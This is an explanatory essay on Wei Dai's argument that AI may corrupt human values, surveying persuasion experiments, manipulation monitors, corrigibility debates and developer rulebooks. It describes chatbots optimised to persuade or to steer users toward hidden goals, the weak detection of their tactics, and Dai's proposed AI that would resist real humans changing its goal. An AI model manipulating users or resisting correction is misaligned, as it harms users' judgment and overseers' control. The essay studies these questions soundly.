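People with simple, fixed values have a further advantage because they wouldn't mind that harm. Dai's examples were people who only want to maximize the complexity of the universe, the level of technology or the glory of their god. They don't think they need to develop morally, so they can tell their AIs to block any message that might change their values. Dai couldn't do the same, because he was uncertain about his values and wanted to keep improving them. He also admitted that he might be willing to manipulate such people himself, especially if they were trying to manipulate him.

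Even someone with fixed values may miss useful facts by blocking messages, but their AI can read the messages and pass on only the facts. This filtering works less well for someone who is morally uncertain, because the messages that might change their values include the ones they most need to hear.

### The dispute over competing AIs

In his newsletter, Shah treated deliberate value corruption as one of many bad things that competing superintelligent AIs could do even if each is aligned. He compared this general danger to the present risk of nuclear war and wasn't sure why Dai had singled out values. He preferred to avoid that situation altogether, though he admitted this seemed very hard. Dai agreed that people should push for coordination, but thought it would most likely fail and also wanted work on technical solutions.

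Dai answered the question about values by saying that the general danger might have a general solution, because AIs could become very good at cooperating. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he suggested that they might merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions, the formulas they use to rank outcomes. Alice's and Bob's AIs could then avoid the outcome in which both lose 7. But Dai expected the terms of any merger to reflect the balance of power beforehand, and he thought manipulation would tilt that balance against people with complex values and moral uncertainty. For example, if Alice has already converted half of Bob's allies, even a peaceful merger will give her values more weight.

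This is a good reason to treat manipulation separately from other conflicts between AIs, but only if manipulation favors attackers or people with simple values. Shah argued that it might not, because if aligned AIs are as capable as their rivals, each user's AI should be able to defend that user against manipulation by other AIs. He acknowledged that this doesn't help if defense is much harder than attack, and said he hadn't thought the question through.

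Christiano gave a more general version of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is roughly that people with aligned AIs can match any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future. But if Bob copies Alice's strategy, he manipulates her in return without stopping her from manipulating him, and both end at −7. He needs an AI that can protect him, and an AI as capable as Alice's can do that only if protection is about as easy to learn as manipulation.

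### How well AI persuasion works

The largest trials so far show that training on a measured result makes AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

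To make a chatbot more persuasive, the team trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of two open models by an average of 2.3 points, and made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points. The method is close to what Dai described, except that it was used to change political opinions rather than values.

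Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The number of checkable claims mattered most. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling them to persuade, but it also made some of them less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

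In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in experiments with 6,923 listeners. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The share of false claims listeners heard had almost no relation to whether they thought the speaker had lied.

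AI can change behavior too. In the same set of experiments, it raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior in experiments that asked people to sign petitions. But effects on attitudes don't always match effects on behavior, so an attacker who wants people to act may have to train the AI specifically to change behavior.

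Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 trials, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of AI on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. These results make it less likely that one clever conversation could permanently convert someone. But an AI that someone talks to every day could renew the effect before it fades.

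### From opinions to values

These trials measured opinions on policy, which can change while values stay the same. A person who learns a new fact about rents may change their mind about a housing policy without changing what they care about. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies almost always report attitudes, intentions or compliance, and don't measure the psychological processes behind them.

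*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring values. The researchers built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from the total good or harm an action does. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two. In some dilemmas, but not others, a harmful act did more good than harm. By comparing people's answers to the two kinds of dilemma, the researchers could estimate separately how much each person cared about rules and about outcomes.

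Participants moved toward their chatbot's outlook. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their concern for rules and 0.98 in their concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, when participants answered the dilemmas alone, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the change carried over to proposed policies such as mandatory vaccination, which the chatbots hadn't discussed. The rule-based chatbot increased people's concern for rules, and a statistical analysis linked that increase to less agreement with 10 of 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no consistent effect on policy views. The link to policy is less certain than the increase itself, because it depends on a statistical model of how one change led to the other. Still, this experiment goes further than the trial by Teng and colleagues,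 which used the same scenarios throughout. The result doesn't establish corruption in Dai's sense, since people might still endorse their new outlook after reflecting well.

### Warnings and monitors

The simplest defense is to tell people what an AI may be doing. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in political attitudes by about 48 per cent. Telling people which way the AI would argue gave no detectable extra protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

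Warnings have done less in other settings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), "Sponsored" labels and a briefing lowered the share of shoppers who chose a promoted product by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5 per cent, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that argued against people's conspiracy beliefs was about as effective when people knew it would try to persuade them. It was much less effective when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

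That last result illustrates why it is hard to defend people against manipulation. Evidence helps an AI talk people out of false beliefs, but making many claims also helps a political persuader who is often wrong. A good defense would have to reduce the effect of the many claims without reducing the effect of good evidence. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether a defense could do this, and they called for further work on making people more discerning rather than more skeptical in general.

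A separate AI could instead monitor the conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favored certain brands and used other manipulative tactics at fixed points. In one version of the defense, an animated dog barked when the monitor detected a tactic, and users could dismiss the alert. This reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. Briefing people beforehand, or making them write a response to each alert, produced no significant reduction. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so the alerts seem to have helped people who mostly didn't report noticing the manipulation. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study split only 150 people across five conditions.

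The tactics in that experiment were fairly obvious. The chatbot might claim to remember the smell of bread, and two human coders agreed 91 per cent of the time on whether a message was manipulative. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues used a subtler chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. Of 488 participants, those who saw live explanations of its tactics and hidden incentives shifted their beliefs 78 per cent less toward its goal. The experiment measured beliefs only right after the conversation, as did *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a trial of similar chatbots with 1,035 people.

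But the explanations came from the manipulator's own plan, which the researchers had it write before each reply and which a real defender would rarely have access to. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately on the labels for 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them. This is good evidence for the difficulty Dai described. People can resist manipulation much better once they know about it, but neither people nor the AI could reliably identify it from the text. The manipulator in this trial also hadn't trained against the defense, which a determined attacker could do.

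## The duty Dai assigns to AI designers and the design he proposed

Dai thinks the people who design AIs have a duty to deal with human safety problems, including value corruption. In "Three AI Safety Related Ideas," he criticizes a tempting way to argue that a system is safe. Researchers assume that a group of humans is safe, argue that the group stays safe when it trains and adds a slightly stronger AI, and repeat the step until the AI is very powerful. Like a mathematical induction with a false first case, this argument proves nothing if the humans aren't safe to begin with. IDA is an obvious candidate for the criticism, because each model in the chain learns from people assisted by the previous one. If those people approve of bad outcomes in unfamiliar situations, the final AI may learn their mistake even if every later step goes as planned.

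Dai argues that AIs may be as unsafe as people, and that even an aligned AI could make human failures worse. He wants designers to ask whether their design would do this more than the alternatives would, and he concludes that they have at least an obligation to prevent their AI from worsening those failures. Shah left this obligation out of the first draft of a summary for his newsletter and added it after Dai pointed out the omission.

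Dai's argument also requires that people be responsible for the result when they can foresee their product making a weakness in its users worse. He doesn't defend this premise. Many would accept it for a casino that targets compulsive gamblers, but some would reject it when competent adults know what they are asking for. Dai also kept the duty modest. He said he wrote that AI should "address" human safety problems rather than "solve" them because he didn't want to imply that a full solution must be possible.

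Dai also sees an opportunity for AI to support the safety mechanisms people already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection. Alternatively, humans, who are probably unsafe, could transfer power to new AIs that engineers have designed from the ground up to be safe.

Shah doubted that an AI could do much here without relying on human judgment. He argued that people have spent thousands of years trying to work out what is good without reaching much consensus, so it seems very hard to build a system that does better and gets everything right. Dai replied that this effort has used a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could support, and that an AI could improve on human performance without being completely correct.

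Dai's preferred long shot was to solve metaphilosophy and program the result into an AI, which could then work out for itself what "good" means. Few people had tried this, so he thought it might be tractable. He was pessimistic mainly because someone would probably build an unsafe AI before anyone could finish the work.

### Easily checked work and philosophy

Designers also influence which kinds of thinking AI speeds up, the subject of the post's third idea. Some problems, such as sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check, and these are near the bottom of the polynomial hierarchy. Proving that a chess move forces a win within a few turns is more like a problem higher up, because the proof has to cover every reply the opponent could make.

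Dai suspects that several alignment methods would mostly speed up work that is easy to check. Philosophy could fall behind even if it isn't high in the hierarchy, because people may not know how to break it into questions with checkable answers. This seems the most plausible version of the worry. Technology would then advance faster than people's understanding of what to do with it. Dai is comparing this future with one without AI, and he accepts that it might still be better than a future with only unaligned AI.

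When a commenter struggled to see how an aligned AI could cause this problem, Dai gave an example. In a hypothetical world without nuclear weapons, someone creates an aligned AI that is excellent at developing them but only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody develop the weapons. But if more than one nation has the AI, and "aligned" means aligned to the user, the weapons will arrive sooner relative to every other kind of progress.

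The commenter asked how a different alignment method would help, since an AI that wants to serve its user would soon acquire whatever skills its designers had left out. Dai agreed that this was an issue and suggested building AIs that are especially good at coordinating, so that they could have an agreement not to develop the weapons in place before anyone invents an AI that is good at making them. But he wondered whether corrigibility would let a user override any such agreement. If all else failed, he wrote, stopping AI development might be the only way to avoid the problem.

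The example shows that AIs can each serve their own user and still leave everyone worse off, though it doesn't show that philosophy will be the skill that lags behind. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* wanted AIs to become better at philosophy relative to their other abilities, but wasn't sure this was possible, because philosophy depends on skills central to general capability, such as reasoning precisely and noticing one's own confusion. If that is right, AIs may become good at philosophy without special effort, but designers will find it hard to make them good at it early.

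### An AI that answers to idealized humans

Dai proposed a design that uses human judgment without depending permanently on the humans who happen to be in charge. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai wrote that accidental and deliberate value corruption had helped motivate the design.

Dai's example of an idealized human is a whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of a person's brain) living in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with other people. No powerful outsider can manipulate this person, and nothing forces them to face strange situations before they are ready. The designers give the AI a final goal that refers to the reflective equilibrium of a group of such people, meaning the views they would settle on once their general principles agreed with their judgments about particular cases.

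Calculating those views would take far too much computing power, at least at first. The designers therefore give the AI a hint that it can serve its final goal by learning from actual humans, for instance by imitating them or inferring their values. This learning is only a means to the final goal. If those humans become corrupted, the AI may eventually be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what to do directly from that goal. Dai credited the idea to a hint from Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer.

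Suppose an AI's users try a new kind of virtual world and within a year want to do almost nothing else. An AI that simply serves its users would build more of it. Dai's AI would treat their enthusiasm as evidence of what idealized humans would want. Once it could estimate the idealized humans' views directly, it might find that they would have rejected the virtual world.

In Shah's draft summary, the AI would start to discount real humans when they began contradicting each other a lot. Dai objected that everyone could be corrupted in the same direction without contradicting each other. He wanted the AI to use the idealized humans' views as soon as it could. Even before then, it should assume that real humans might become corrupt at any time in ways it can't detect, and protect itself accordingly. In particular, it should resist any attempt they make to change its final goal.

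The design is weakest in this early period. Until the AI can estimate the idealized humans' views, it has to act on what real people tell it, so corruption can do lasting damage before the AI can correct for it. Dai claimed only that the AI would have "a chance" of recovering.

### Judging from a safe distance

Shah's main objection to idealized humans was that people who live through a situation often judge it better than people who think about it from afar. He quoted a blog post about the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, accepted an offer to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must already have known it was very unpleasant, yet the experience taught him something that descriptions had not. Shah also applied Dai's own argument to idealized humans, saying that the real world would be a distributional shift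 for people who had lived only in a safe simulation, so their judgments about it might be unreliable.

Christiano answered that idealized humans can choose any experience they think would improve their views. Dai similarly said that they could even undergo waterboarding once they had worked out how to do so safely. Shah had thought that idealized humans were meant to be kept away from experiences that might corrupt them. He now saw that they were meant to be able to have such experiences when ready, and he withdrew his claim that he would trust real humans more. His newsletter nevertheless includes the objection without the retraction.

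Some difficulties with the design remain after the retraction. Christiano mentioned Vladimir Slepnev's worry that idealized humans might conclude they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. He also mentioned Dai's own worry that they might selfishly favor themselves over the real people they are supposed to represent. Shah thought Dai's worry was close to his own point about waterboarding, since an idealized person might refuse to be waterboarded even though the experience matters for deciding what to do for someone else.

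Another commenter pointed out that idealized humans may be worse than real ones when considered apart from their surroundings. They could be inaccurate predictions of how a person would behave, or simulations that stay sane for only an hour. They would also have ordinary human weaknesses outside their safe environment. The commenter suggested that a good enough environment might let them build more accurate models of humans, so that early errors wouldn't affect the final result. The design then depends on idealized humans being competent enough to improve their successors. This is also an assumption about human safety, but a weaker one than trusting everybody in the real world.

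### Corrigible to whom?

An AI that resists changes to its final goal isn't corrigible in the usual sense. Dai wants it to resist because the people making the change may be corrupted. But the AI would also stop uncorrupted people from fixing a mistake in the goal, such as a bad description of the idealized humans by its designers. A corrigible AI would accept that fix, but it would accept harmful changes too.

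Corrigibility also requires someone to be in charge, and Dai and Christiano discussed in the thread who that would be. Dai noted that Christiano's essay on corrigibility described a single overseer who trained the AI, supplied its preferences and received its help. Christiano said he usually imagined an overseer, such as a Google engineer, and a separate end user, such as a visitor to Google's website. The overseer trains the AI to answer questions like "what should the agent do to be corrigible to this customer?", and the agent then acts on the answers.

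Dai objected that such an agent wouldn't let a customer modify it or shut it down, and wouldn't explain how to hack into a bank. He suggested calling it "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" instead. Christiano had already accepted that the agent would be imperfectly corrigible to users because Google's engineers have imperfect motives, as with other technologies.

This makes corrigibility less reassuring as an answer to value corruption. If an assistant is changing a customer's values for the worse, the customer may not be able to correct it. The company can, but only if it notices the change and wants to stop it.

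### The dispute over whose job it is

Most of the early readers who replied at length accepted that human safety problems were real, but they disagreed about who should deal with them. Shah featured both posts in issue 37 of his newsletter and wrote that the problems were neglected. He hoped to solve them by training AIs' human supervisors not to have these problems, since this would make the technical problem much easier. Each AI would have its own highly trained supervisors and would learn from them to consider whether people were ready for a technology before handing it over.

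Dai asked whether these supervisors would also have to stop people without the same training from running an AI. Shah said they probably would, though he hadn't thought about it much. Dai then argued that this much power carries a high risk of corrupting the supervisors, and that it would be hard to find training that reliably prevents this. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled the approach out. Shah's plan reduces the number of people whose values must stay sound, but it exposes those people to far more temptation.

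Christiano replied that training could help only with the overseers. He said that making them safe was necessary for alignment in his sense, but that protecting the users was "something else altogether". Alignment remained his own priority, but he suggested several ways to protect users, including research on what corrupts human values and on AIs that help people clarify what they really want. He also thought that designers of potentially manipulative technologies could make a huge difference by choosing better default settings. He expected AIs to do most of the thinking about these problems eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen before then.

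Christiano's division is useful because a solution for overseers may not help users. But it doesn't rebut Dai's argument about duty, since the same company trains the overseers' AI and chooses the defaults that users encounter.

In January 2019, Richard Ngo, then a newcomer to the field, listed "the human safety problem" among six arguments for taking AI safety seriously and credited Dai with its recent prominence. In Ngo's version, no human is safe enough to hold absolute power, so an AI that carries out the values of even a very altruistic person isn't enough. He imagined running his own brain for a billion years and thought his values would very likely drift in ways his original self would reject. Giving power to a committee might reduce the variation, but he doubted that any existing institution, including democracy, would be reliable over thousands of years.

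Dai asked how this differed from the misuse of AI, another item on the list. Ngo answered that misuse was about how people might behave badly in the near term, under current governments. A few wise and benevolent rulers with an obedient AI could prevent misuse, Ngo said, but the human safety problem would remain, because nobody knows of an arrangement likely to keep working in the long term. Dai accepted the distinction but wanted "human safety problems" to cover both.

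Ngo later added a note to the list that he no longer really thought of this argument as an AI safety problem. In the note, he didn't give a reason or deny that the problem was real. He had already suggested in his original entry that people might be able to postpone dealing with the problem until civilization was stable. Waiting would be reasonable for drift over a billion years, but it would do little about an assistant that distorts its users' judgment now.

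### Legible and illegible problems

In November 2025 Dai shifted attention from AI designers to the people who decide whether to release AI. He called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. He argued that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see a serious unsolved problem, but may well release it with an illegible problem unsolved.

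If an AI has one legible problem and one illegible problem, solving the legible one removes its makers' only reason to wait. They then release the AI sooner, which leaves less time to work on the illegible one. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems can have low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

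Commenters questioned whether leaders wait for legible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release AIs despite legible problems, fixing those problems speeds up release less than Dai supposed, and explaining less legible problems also achieves less. Dai also reported Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, before they can make progress on a less legible one.

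Dai listed problems he had tried to make legible, including several under human-AI safety. One of these is that power granted by AI may corrupt human values or "perhaps" reveal a dismaying truth about them. He felt some hopelessness about explaining the whole list to the relevant people. One hope was that future AI advisors would understand the problems, but this depends on AIs being good at philosophy, and he thought that need was itself still largely illegible. He also suggested persuading leaders that problems they can't see probably exist, so that they don't go ahead just because no known problems remain.

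### Developers' current rules

Dai traced his 2025 argument to his reaction to the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. The news made Dai feel bad and he couldn't explain why, even though he had often asked for more philosophers in the field. A commenter replied that joining Anthropic was one way to make illegible problems legible to the people there. Carlsmith became a lead author of the company's main statement of how its models should behave.

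In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favor good judgment over strict rules. They want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and to weigh their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests without being paternalistic. They reject helpfulness that amounts to pleasing the user. Their approach goes further than the definition of alignment that Dai criticized in 2018, and they accept at least part of the duty he described.

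Anthropic's approach to control, however, is nearly the opposite of Dai's design. Askell and colleagues generally rank human oversight above the model's own ethics for the current period, because imperfect training could unintentionally give a model bad values. They say Claude should not undermine legitimate oversight even when confident in its reasoning, though this doesn't mean obeying whatever an individual user says. Ranking oversight first protects against a badly trained AI, which is the more immediate danger if training is as unreliable as they say. It offers less protection if the overseers' values become corrupted.

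OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one aim is for models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations. If Dai is right about human values, a model could apply them faithfully in those situations and still go wrong.

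*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from OpenAI's new rules on the gap between what users want now and what they would want after reflection. OpenAI warns against a model that optimizes for immediate approval, and also against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants or what future society should choose. The model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and it may raise these points. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

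Dai's AI would break this last rule, because it would act on a prediction of what idealized humans would conclude even when real humans object. OpenAI's rule protects users from an AI that predicts badly or uses "your better self would agree" as an excuse, but it leaves the final decision with a person whose judgment may already be distorted. Mowshowitz describes this position as warning people about a foolish choice and then letting them make it.

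Users may also be able to turn off some of the protection. OpenAI added its guidance on supporting human agency as defaults, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults and that users and developers can change them. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user might regret sending an angry email, a mistake most people can recognize after a night's sleep. This gives a model little help with a user who has to decide whether to shut down a game full of seemingly sentient creatures, where further reflection may not lead to an answer anyone has reason to trust.
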